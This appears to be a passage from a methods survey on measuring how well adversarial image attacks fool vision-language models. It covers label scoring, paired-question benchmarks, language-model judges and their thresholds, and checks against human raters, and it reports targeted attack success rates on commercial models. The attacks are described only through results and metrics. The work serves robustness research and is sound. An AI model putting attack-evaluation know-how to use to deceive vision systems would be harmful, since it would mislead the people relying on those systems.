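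On the adversarial images, o1-v's accuracy rose from about 54% with the least reasoning to about 60% with the most. It was between about 88% and 93% on the clean versions, and between about 72% and 80% on ImageNet-A. Its best result on the adversarial images was still more than 25 percentage points below its worst on the clean ones.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4V misdescribed 45% of the adversarial images. With the least reasoning, o1-v mislabelled about 46%. The two figures measure different things because GPT-4V wrote open descriptions, while o1-v chose labels. GPT-4V also made no errors on the clean photographs, while o1-v got roughly one clean image in ten wrong.

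Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that the Attack-Bard images were not designed to attack o1-v. The model's accuracy on them is therefore best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

### Hardened models and longer reasoning

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that longer reasoning helps more against adversarial images if the model is already fairly robust. They tested this with both methods on 200 adversarial images from Attack-Bard and their clean versions.

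The direct-choice test compared three versions of LLaVA. One has the ordinary CLIP encoder and another the FARE encoder. The third, Delta2LLaVA, was trained on adversarial images both when its encoder was trained and later, when the whole model was taught to follow instructions about images. Each model chose between the correct label and 29 others picked at random. It either answered immediately with a number or wrote a detailed description of the image before answering.

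McDonald and colleagues also tested two much larger models, which had to choose among all 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the drop in each model's accuracy on the adversarial images, in percentage points.

| Model | Labels | Clean, at once | Clean, reasoned | Adversarial, at once | Adversarial, reasoned | Loss, at once | Loss, reasoned |
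|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 30 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 30 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 30 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 1,000 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 1,000 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 49.5 |

Reasoning raised every model's accuracy on the adversarial images, but only the two hardened models' gains were statistically significant at the 1% level. This is thin evidence that only hardened models benefit. With reasoning, ordinary LLaVA got a net 13 more of the 200 images right and the hardened FARE-LLaVA got a net 19 more, a difference of six images.

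Reasoning increased the loss for the three models without hardening, because it helped more on clean images than on adversarial ones. It hardly changed the loss for the hardened models, since it helped about equally on both. Reasoning seems to have made the hardened models better at choosing labels in general, without specifically countering the attack.

The number of labels also affects accuracy. McDonald and colleagues gave the large models 1,000 labels so that their accuracy on clean images would be similar to that of the smaller models. Qwen's 18.0% and LLaVA's 44.5% accuracy on adversarial images therefore come from tests of different difficulty and do not show which model is more robust.

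### Letting Claude read the description

On the caption route, the same three versions of LLaVA described each image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then chose a label from the description alone. McDonald and colleagues ran Claude with low reasoning effort and again with high effort, which allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The prompt required Claude to pick a category from the list and reply with nothing else.

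The researchers report 200 classes, but the list printed with the prompt has 163 entries, including the stray word "category".

More reasoning by Claude did not raise accuracy on adversarial images when the descriptions came from ordinary LLaVA. With descriptions from a hardened model, Claude at low effort did better than o1-v at its highest effort. That comparison is loose, because o1-v saw the images directly and had a different prompt.

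One published example shows why the describer matters so much. The adversarial image is of an American coot, a black water bird:

| Describer | Description of the adversarial image | Claude, low effort | Claude, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | a person swimming, in a colourful abstract picture | seashore | seashore |
| FARE-LLaVA | a black duck swimming, possibly in a lake or pond | drake | drake |
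| Delta2LLaVA | a black bird, possibly a duck, swimming | redshank | American coot |

Ordinary LLaVA's description doesn't mention a bird, so Claude could not identify one. The main strength of the caption route is that, if the second model and the list of labels stay fixed, differences in accuracy come from the descriptions.

The example also shows that a label can poorly reflect a caption's quality. The hardened models' descriptions are nearly equivalent, and both suggest a duck. Yet FARE-LLaVA's description fails at both levels of effort, while Delta2LLaVA's fails at one and passes at the other. Claude was probably guessing at high effort, since nothing in "a black bird, possibly a duck" identifies a coot. A rater asked whether the main subject is right would probably treat the two descriptions alike.

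McDonald and colleagues do not discuss the human judgments in earlier work and report no comparison between Claude's labels and raters' opinions. They marked the errors in the three coot descriptions by severity, treating "duck" as a milder error than "person", but the final score does not include this distinction.

### Asking the same question about two images

An evaluator can also replace the caption with short questions, which can cover details as well as the main object. *NaturalBench* (2024) contains 10,000 such items, each an image, a question and an answer that people have verified. It uses unaltered photographs, chosen because they are easy for people but hard for models.

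To build it, the developers looked for pairs of similar photographs that CLIP and a second model confused by matching one photograph with the other's caption. They hired people to discard pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions with a different answer for each photograph. Two people checked every item by choosing one of the two possible answers or "Unanswerable", and the developers kept the item only if both people picked the correct answer.

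Each test in *NaturalBench* consists of two photographs and two questions. The answer to "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" might be "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the individual answers right, but it never answers a question correctly for both photographs. *NaturalBench* therefore also reports how often a model does so, and how often it gets all four pairings of question and photograph right. A model guessing at random gets all four right (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

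The table gives some of the results as percentages. The first row is a calculation for yes-or-no questions, and the others are from *NaturalBench*.

| | Single answers | Same question, both images | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
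| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

BLIP-2 beats random guessing on single answers but does worse than guessing on the other two measures, because it tends to give the same answer whatever the image shows. An ordinary accuracy figure would not show this. Models newer than o3 may well have come much closer to human performance, but the reason for pairing the images still holds.

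The developers also tested how well a model could answer questions about images without seeing them. They trained GPT-3.5, which handles only text, on half the questions and answers from several older collections and tested it on the other half. It did far better than chance, and sometimes as well as a version of LLaVA trained with the images. Some questions, such as whether a picture contains a black giraffe, could be answered with common sense alone, and others had one answer that was nearly always right. On *NaturalBench*, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance after the same kind of training.

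A wrong answer can also come from a model's preference for certain answers. When the developers adjusted the cut-off between the two answers so that GPT-4o had to give each one twice in every group of four, its score for getting all four right rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. (The 40.5% differs slightly from the table's figure because the scoring method was different.) So GPT-4o could often tell the photographs apart even when its ordinary answers didn't show it. The adjustment relies on the pairing, so it can't improve a model's answers in normal use.

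*NaturalBench* does not include altered images, but an evaluator could apply its design to them. Given altered photographs of a dog and a horse, the model would get credit only if it answered "yes" when asked whether the first shows a dog and "no" when asked the same about the second. A model that an attack pushes towards "yes" would get no credit for the half of its answers that happen to be right.

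### What a label leaves out

Label scoring misses errors in the parts of the caption that the label doesn't cover. If an attack changes "A golden retriever runs along a beach" to "A golden retriever runs past a burning car", any competent second model will still choose "golden retriever". Label scoring is at best a version of the main-subject rule and misses the same errors. Asking questions about the caption can catch some of them, but only in details the evaluator thought to ask about, which would not include a burning car.

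Labels can also make a good caption count as wrong. Claude's list includes "car wheel", "seat belt", "buckle" and "tile roof", which are often small parts of a larger scene. "A red car parked outside a house" could be a good caption for a photograph labelled "car wheel", but the second model would probably pick another label. The list contains both "grand piano" and "upright", and the caption "a person playing the piano" doesn't show which is correct.

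When a caption is vague, the scorer may guess the right label and pass a caption that does not identify the object, which lowers sensitivity. A label that is too narrow causes the opposite error, which lowers specificity.

Short lists make guessing easier. If the 29 wrong labels for the coot photograph are drawn at random from the other 161 on Claude's list, the chance that "drake" (a male duck) is among them is 29/161, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, a model that mistakes the coot for a black duck may well choose "American coot" and be marked correct.

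When the model under test chooses a label directly, it sees these hints itself. A model that would have captioned a photograph as "an insect on a leaf" may recognise a weevil when "weevil" is one of 30 options. The prompt that McDonald and colleagues used asks the model to describe the image before answering, but this doesn't solve the problem because the list comes before the description. The description may therefore differ from what the model would write if simply asked for a caption.

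Label scoring also still requires people to check that the altered images are recognisable. In a separate experiment by McDonald and colleagues, an attacker with full access tried to make Delta2LLaVA identify a football as a cube. The successful attacks visibly changed the ball's shape towards a cube, so "cube" may have been a fair answer.

### Controls for guessing

The most important control is to run the clean images through the same pipeline, with the same prompt, labels and second model. When Delta2LLaVA reasoned first, it got 27% of the adversarial images and 27.5% of the clean ones wrong, so the attack had no measurable effect on its accuracy. Without the clean images, the 27% error rate might have been mistaken for a moderately successful attack.

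Nobody has changed the pixels of a photograph with misleading words on it, so there is no earlier version to use as the clean image. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) provide cleaned versions of such photographs as a baseline, which lets an evaluator see how much of the error comes from the words.

To measure how often the second model finds the right label without useful information, the evaluator can give it one image's caption with another image's list of labels and count how often it picks the second image's label. With 30 options, this should happen about 3.3% of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that the list reveals the answer, for example because the correct label is often the only animal on it. If a model chooses a label directly from the image, the evaluator can swap the images instead of the captions.

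If g is the rate of correct guesses and A the measured accuracy, the share of images r that the model really identified is

$$r = \frac{A - g}{1 - g}$$

With 30 labels, g = 3.3%, and the correction lowers ordinary LLaVA's score only slightly, from 44.5% to r = 42.6%. With a yes-or-no question, g = 50%, and LLaVA's 67.3% on single answers in *NaturalBench* falls to 34.6%. The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it fails. An adversarial image may instead push the model towards a particular wrong answer, and the correction is then too large.

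Shuffling does not detect guesses from vague captions, because a vague caption of a different photograph will usually point to the wrong kind of object. To measure these guesses, the evaluator can write vague but true captions, such as "a dark bird on water" for the coot, and count how often the second model still names the exact class. If it often does, many captions may be useless even when accuracy under attack is high.

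An "unclear" option reduces the problem. Suppose that under attack, 120 of 200 captions name the object, 40 are true but vague, and 40 are wrong. If the second model has to choose a label and guesses half of the vague ones correctly, accuracy is 70%. If it can answer "unclear" and does so only for the vague captions, the result is 60% right, 20% unclear and 20% wrong. The people who checked *NaturalBench* had such an option, but Claude did not in the test by McDonald and colleagues.

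The second model may answer "unclear" too often, so the evaluator should also report how often it does so for captions of clean images. Refusals still need a separate category, because a second model that must choose a label will pick one even for a refusal, and the refusal will then almost always count as a wrong description.

The order of the labels can also matter. *NaturalBench* found that many models favour "B" in multiple-choice questions. McDonald and colleagues put their 30 labels in random order, which stops such a preference from consistently favouring the correct answer. Claude's list was alphabetical, and running the captions again with the list in a different order would show how many of its chosen labels depend on the order.

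An evaluator should publish the results of these controls with the main figures. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent. It tests scorers such as CLIPScore with ten robustness checks and also compares them with human ratings.

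## Using a language model to judge the captions

A language model can rate how similar two captions are in meaning. It needs no fixed list of labels and, unlike CIDEr, can rate "a puppy by the sea" and "a dog on the beach" as nearly the same. Researchers now commonly use these ratings to score targeted attacks on commercial models. The success rates they report depend on the language model used and the cut-off for success, both of which differ between studies.

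### Rating two captions from 0 to 1

Some targeted attacks try to make the tested model describe an adversarial image as if it were a second photograph, the target image. To evaluate such an attack, the evaluator asks the tested model for a short caption of each image. A separate language model, the judge, reads the two captions without seeing either image and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating reaches a threshold.

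Let M be the tested model, J the judge, xᵢ the adversarial image, tᵢ the target image and τ the threshold. Then

$$s_i = J\big(M(x_i),\, M(t_i)\big), \qquad \text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the rating reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call the rating GPTScore, after an earlier method of evaluating text with language models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and a later paper by Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, print almost identical prompts for it. The prompt asks mainly whether the captions share a subject, and tells the judge to ignore differences in phrasing and minor details. Extra information in one caption should not cost much unless it contradicts the other. The prompt also explains the scale:

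| Rating | Meaning given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly identical in meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, highly related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject, some details differ |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, different perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two captions should share at least a subject, while at 0.3 a common theme is enough. If the target image shows a child eating cake, the caption "a family having a picnic" might pass at 0.3 but fail at 0.5. The rating ranges share endpoints at 0.5 and 0.7 and leave out the values between 0.2 and 0.3, so a borderline pair could reasonably get more than one rating.

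The advantage of using the tested model's own caption of the target is that the attack doesn't have to make the model write "cake" if it always describes the target as "dessert". But if the model misdescribes the target, the attack has to reproduce that mistake to succeed. The target captions also differ between models, so two models tested on the same images are not judged by exactly the same standard.

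A caption with a high rating resembles the target, but it may still describe the original image. Suppose the target caption is "a birthday cake on a table", and the captioning model describes an altered photograph of a dog as "a dog next to a birthday cake". Because the prompt allows extra information, the language model could accept this caption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, define success more strictly, as a response that describes the target's content rather than the original image's. Under their definition, the caption with the dog is at best a doubtful success.

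### Matching keywords

Many researchers report a second measure, the keyword matching rate. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced it to replace the main-object rule, partly because of the vagueness already mentioned and partly because earlier studies had not defined what counted as a match. A single object also leaves out much of the picture. For example, a caption that mentions cake but no child captures only part of the target.

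In the new method, people label each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". A judge, GPT-4o in the 2025 study, then looks for each keyword in the caption of the adversarial image. It accepts words with a similar meaning, so "chew" can match "bite". The keyword matching rate for an image is

$$\text{KMR}_i = \frac{\text{keywords found in the caption}}{\text{keywords labelled for the target}}$$

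The researchers report the share of images that reach each of three levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which they describe as matching at least one keyword, over half of them, and all of them. With three keywords per image, the levels require one, two and three matches. With five keywords, a single match gives only 0.2 and fails the lowest level, so the number of keywords affects how strict the test is.

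People still choose the keywords, and different people might choose different ones. But they choose them before seeing any captions, and others can reuse the list. The judge also returns the words it matched, so a reader can check each decision, whereas the similarity prompt calls for a number without explanation. The researchers checked 20% of the keyword results by hand for consistency.

The same set of keywords works for every model and attack, so labelling takes much less work than rating captions. The researchers still found it too much work when they expanded their test from 100 images to 1,000, so they reported similarity at several thresholds instead.

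The table compares the two measures, in per cent. The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the last three from Zhao and colleagues, who tested a newer attack and used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the judge for both measures.

| Tested model | Keywords, 0.25 | Keywords, 0.5 | Keywords, 1.0 | Similarity, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 54 | 13 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75 | 53 | 11 | 78 |
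| Claude 3.5 | 31 | 18 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 48 | 16 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99 | 88 | 48 | 97 |

The similarity measure gives a higher success rate than the loosest keyword level on GPT-4o but a lower one on GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator can't convert one measure into the other. For the same attack on the same images, GPT-4o's success rate is 95% by similarity and 13% when all keywords are required. The 13% is a better guide to how often the model described the target in detail.

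Some matches at the loosest keyword level are probably accidental. Zhao and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, an older attack that hardly works on the three newer models. It succeeded on 0–3% of images by the similarity measure, yet 13–17% of the resulting captions reached the loosest keyword level and 3–8% reached the middle one. None contained every keyword. A success rate of 69% at the loosest level may therefore include some matches that would have occurred without the attack.

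### How much the threshold changes

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* compares its own attack, M-Attack, with an older one, AnyAttack, on 1,000 images. The comparison shows how the success rate changes when different thresholds are applied to the same ratings. The figures are percentages.

| Threshold | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | GPT-4o, M-Attack | Gemini 2.0, AnyAttack | Gemini 2.0, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack |
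|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9 | 86.8 | 31.4 | 76.3 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 8.2 | 61.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | 1.8 | 39.9 | 0.8 | 28.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by about 25 percentage points and AnyAttack's by about 34, to a fifth of its value at 0.3. M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, the order of the attacks reverses, although the differences are small.

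Every column has the same success rate at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and the same rate at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge evidently used only a few values, although the scale looks continuous. The prompt's ranges begin at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so many ratings may fall exactly on a threshold. The success rate could then change greatly depending on whether success means "above 0.3", as in the 2025 paper, or "at least 0.3". An evaluator should state which rule applies and publish the distribution of ratings.

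### Two judges on the same captions

Shahgir and colleagues tested the effect of changing the judge. They used two versions of an attack on six open vision-language models, with three sets of 1,000 image pairs, which gave 36,000 pairs of captions. Two judges, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, each rated every caption pair.

The ratings had a correlation of 0.937, which is very high. But GPT-6.1 Terra's ratings were 0.116 higher on average. With a threshold of 0.5, this raised the success rate in every test:

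| Images | Version of the attack | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 Terra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first set | Original | 72.6% | 82.4% | 9.8 points |
| ImageNet, first set | Improved | 76.2% | 85.3% | 9.1 points |
| ImageNet, other classes | Original | 69.5% | 80.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, other classes | Improved | 74.3% | 84.1% | 9.8 points |
| ObjectNet | Original | 53.6% | 68.6% | 15.0 points |
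| ObjectNet | Improved | 59.6% | 73.0% | 13.4 points |

(ObjectNet is another collection of object photographs.)

Two judges whose ratings correlate highly can still disagree about whether an attack succeeded, because correlation ignores a constant difference between their ratings. If one judge rates a pair of captions 0.42, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.3 but fails at 0.5. If a second judge rates the same pair 0.116 higher, at 0.536, the attack succeeds at both thresholds.

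The same shift can be applied to a whole test. Suppose a judge gives ten pairs the ratings 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.32, 0.42, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and a second judge adds exactly 0.116 to each. Their correlation is a perfect 1, but the success rates differ:

| Threshold | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |

If the second judge always rates a pair c higher than the first, its success rate is higher by the share of pairs that the first judge rated at least τ − c but below τ. The gap is largest when many ratings lie just below the threshold. With real judges, the difference varies from pair to pair and only averages 0.116, so subtracting 0.116 from every rating would not make two studies equivalent.

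The judge also affects comparisons between attacks. The improved attack raised the average rating by nearly the same amount under both judges, 0.029 and 0.028 on the first set of images. But it raised the success rate by 3.7 percentage points under Qwen3.8-27B and 2.9 under GPT-6.1 Terra. Shahgir and colleagues explain that GPT-6.1 Terra already counted most pairs as successes, which left fewer failures for the improved attack to turn into successes. For Gemma 4 12B, one of the tested models, the gain was 5.5 points under Qwen3.8-27B and 2.0 under GPT-6.1 Terra.

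Changing the judge can also change the order of the tested models. Under Qwen3.8-27B, the original attack succeeded against Gemma on 77.9% of the first set, slightly less often than against Qwen3-VL (79.4%) and InternVL3.5 (79.2%). Under GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemma had the highest rate of the three, at 89.2%. These gaps are only a point or two, too small to justify ranking the models under either judge.

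Ordinary confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about the judge's ratings. In a separate comparison on 3,000 image pairs, Shahgir and colleagues found that the improved attack raised the success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol by 4.33 points, with a 95% interval from 2.66 to 6.01. That interval accounts for which image pairs were chosen but assumes that Qwen3.8-27B's ratings are right. Changing the judge moved the overall success rates by 9 to 15 points.

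The comparison also doesn't show which judge is better, because no human raters scored the captions. GPT-6.1 Terra may be too generous, or Qwen3.8-27B may be too strict. Even when two judges agree closely, both can differ from human opinion.

Reporting the success rate at every threshold, as Shahgir and colleagues do for part of their results, shows whether one attack's lead over another depends on the chosen cut-off. Saving the captions allows a new judge to rate them along with new ones if a commercial judge changes or becomes unavailable.

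### Success rates on 2026 models

The latest revision of Zhao and colleagues' paper covers several of the newest commercial models, and two other 2026 papers report similar tests. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The table gives the three papers' results for their own attacks, in the order Zhao, Jia and Shahgir, all with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

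| Tested model | Success rate | Judge | Threshold | Image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.5 | 1,000 |
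| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.5 | 1,000 |

A stronger version of the attack by Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under all of these protocols, targeted attacks still often succeed on current commercial models.

The two success rates on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% and 36.8%, do not show that the first attack is stronger, because the judge, the threshold and the photographs also differ. A threshold of 0.3 alone would favour the first result. In tests by Shahgir and colleagues, changing only the photographs, from the first ImageNet set to ObjectNet, lowered the success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol from 36.8% to 17.3%.

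Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for a success rate of 60% runs from about 50% to 69%. Elsewhere in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, experiments that appear to use the same settings give 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, the corresponding results are 76%, 72% and 58%. The researchers left the models' default random sampling on, which may explain some of the variation.

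A set of 100 pairs can also be unusually easy. The attack by Jia, Qin and colleagues had an average success rate across six commercial models of 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs, but 85.5% on the 100 pairs they used for smaller experiments. The two older attacks they tested on both sets also did about 10 percentage points better on the smaller one, so the full set gives a better estimate of the absolute success rate.

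The same problem affects comparisons over time when the judge changes. Zhao and colleagues report 99% success on GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge, and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. GPT-6 Astra is probably harder to attack, but the 39-point difference does not measure how much harder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings and keywords only approximate whether a response conveys the target's meaning.

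### Why a low similarity does not mean a correct caption

All these measures test whether the caption reached the attacker's target. An untargeted test has to determine whether the caption is false, and similarity to a target cannot show that. For example, if an altered photograph shows a golden retriever on a beach and the target caption is "a slice of cake on a plate", a caption can be false without resembling the target.

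| Caption of the altered image | Similar to the target? | True of the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| A golden retriever runs along a beach | No | Yes |
| An animal outdoors | No | Yes, but vague |
| A horse runs along a beach | No | No |
| A piece of cake on a dish | Yes | No |

The first three captions would all get ratings near 0, so the evaluator would record three failed attacks, even though one caption names the wrong animal and another is almost useless. So 100% minus the targeted success rate isn't the share of correct captions. If the target is clearly false for the original photograph, the targeted success rate is closer to a minimum for the share of wrong captions.

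Failed targeted attacks often still produce poor captions. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports how often models gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", when three older attacks failed. The share was 6–21% for GPT-4o, 11–29% for Claude 3.5 and 45–76% for Gemini 2.0. The 45% is for AttackVLM, which succeeded on at most 1% of images for Gemini 2.0 in the main test, so an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would conclude that Gemini had resisted it almost completely. Some of the vagueness may have other causes, and measuring it on clean images would show how much the attacks add.

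Replacing the target caption with the model's caption for the clean image would make the test more like an untargeted one, but the usual prompt would still be unsuitable. The prompt has the judge ignore minor details, so "a poodle runs along a beach" could get a high rating when compared with "a golden retriever runs along a beach".

VisInject measures separately whether the output changed and whether it reached the target. However, its "human" labels came from Claude, so they can't show whether people would agree with the scores.

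For an untargeted test, the evaluator can instead give a vision-language judge the photograph and the caption, and ask whether the caption gets the main subject wrong or whether any statement in it is false. As in label scoring, the judge needs an "unclear" option, and refusals need a separate category.

RobustMLLMJudge is a 2026 test of judges that receive manipulated images. In a captioning study, the judge should be given the clean photograph, for the same reason that CLIPScore should. It can still misidentify what the photograph shows, and so reject a good caption or accept a bad one.

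## Checking an automated scorer against human raters

To check an automated scorer, people have to judge some of the same captions. The sample can be fairly small. At 30 seconds per rating, three raters need about 7.5 hours in total for 300 captions, compared with 250 hours for 10,000. Their ratings show how often the scorer errs and in which direction, and the evaluator can use them to correct the failure rate the scorer reports for the captions nobody rated.

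### Drawing and rating the sample

The evaluator first fixes the scorer's version, prompt and threshold, then checks the scorer on rated captions that were not used to choose the prompt or threshold. The scorer will look better on captions that were used for that choice than it does on others.

The sample should include captions from every captioning model, every attack and the clean images, drawn at random within each group. Most captions of clean images are acceptable, so including them shows how often the scorer wrongly flags a caption when there is no attack.

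Rating mainly the captions that the scorer flagged will find most of the errors, but it overstates the share of errors that the scorer catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 captions are wrong, and the scorer flags 45 of them along with 76 acceptable ones. If people rate all 121 flagged captions and only 121 of the 879 others, they will find about one of the five errors that the scorer missed. The scorer will then seem to catch 98% of wrong captions, when it catches 90%. The evaluator can correct this by giving each rated unflagged caption a weight of 879/121, or about 7.3.

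At least three raters then judge each caption by the same written rule as the scorer, without seeing its verdicts. Their majority vote serves as the correct answer, and their agreement with each other is the benchmark for the scorer's agreement with them.

### Four ways to compare verdicts

Suppose raters and a scorer judge the same 300 captions, with these results:

| | Raters: wrong | Raters: acceptable | Total |
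|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags the caption | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Scorer passes the caption | 8 | 202 | 210 |
| Total | 81 | 219 | 300 |

Raw agreement is the share of captions with matching verdicts from the scorer and the human raters, here 275 of 300 (91.7%). Sensitivity is the share of wrong captions that the scorer flags, 73 of 81 (90%). Specificity is the share of acceptable captions that it passes, 202 of 219 (92%).

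Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for matches that would occur by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The scorer flags 30% of captions as wrong, the raters call 27% wrong, and their verdicts match on 91.7% of captions. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would match on 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.73 = 59.2%, so kappa is (0.917 − 0.592)/(1 − 0.592) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

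Raw agreement can be misleading when few captions are wrong. The table compares a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity to a useless one that passes every caption.

| Captions truly wrong | Scorer | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Useful | 91.4% | 0.80 | 90% | 92% |
| 30% | Passes everything | 70.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | Useful | 91.9% | 0.49 | 90% | 92% |
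| 5% | Passes everything | 95.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

When 5% of captions are wrong, the useless scorer agrees with the raters more often than the useful one does. Kappa is a better way to detect the useless scorer, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.49 for the useful scorer, even though that scorer's error rates haven't changed. Kappas measured on heavily attacked captions and on clean captions therefore aren't comparable. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of wrong captions in this way, and the evaluator needs both to correct a failure rate.

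### Whether a scorer can replace a rater

Human raters don't agree with each other perfectly, so a scorer doesn't have to agree with them perfectly either. A fair test leaves out one rater at a time and, for each caption, compares both that rater's verdict and the scorer's with the verdicts of the remaining raters. If the scorer matches the remaining raters at least as often as the omitted raters do, it is about as good as one more human rater at judging single captions.

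Passing this test would not justify replacing all the raters. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel in a majority vote, but one scorer may make the same mistake on every caption of a certain kind. The evaluator should also run the test separately for each captioning model, because a scorer could pass on average while being too harsh on one of them.

When raters split two to one over a vague caption, a scorer that agrees with the minority is not clearly wrong. An evaluator can compare the whole distribution of ratings instead of single verdicts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes a measure of the distance between the raters' distribution and the judge's.

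### Judges and older scorers on long captions

Cheng and colleagues used the more than 6,000 human comparisons they collected for CapArena to test automated scorers. They measured how often a scorer's verdict (a win for either caption or a tie) matched the human verdict. They also replaced all the human verdicts with the scorer's, ranked the 14 models again, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

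| Scorer | Same verdict as people | Correlation between model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| Preferring the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 62.5% | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o, also given a human caption | 62.7% | 0.943 |
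| A second person | 68.3% | |

(The last row is lower than the 78% agreement between people mentioned earlier, probably because it includes ties and gives equal weight to the hardest comparisons.)

CLIPScore did well on short captions but does poorly here. It agrees with human raters about a third of the time, and its ranking of the models is closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself. CIDEr's ranking is also partly reversed. Among the older scorers, only METEOR comes close to performing as well as a rule that always chooses the longer caption.

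GPT-4o agreed with people somewhat less often than a second person did, and the gap was similar on easy and hard comparisons. When the two models being compared differed greatly in quality, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 74.0% of the time and a second person matched it 81.0% of the time. For the most closely matched models, the figures were 55.7% and 62.0%.

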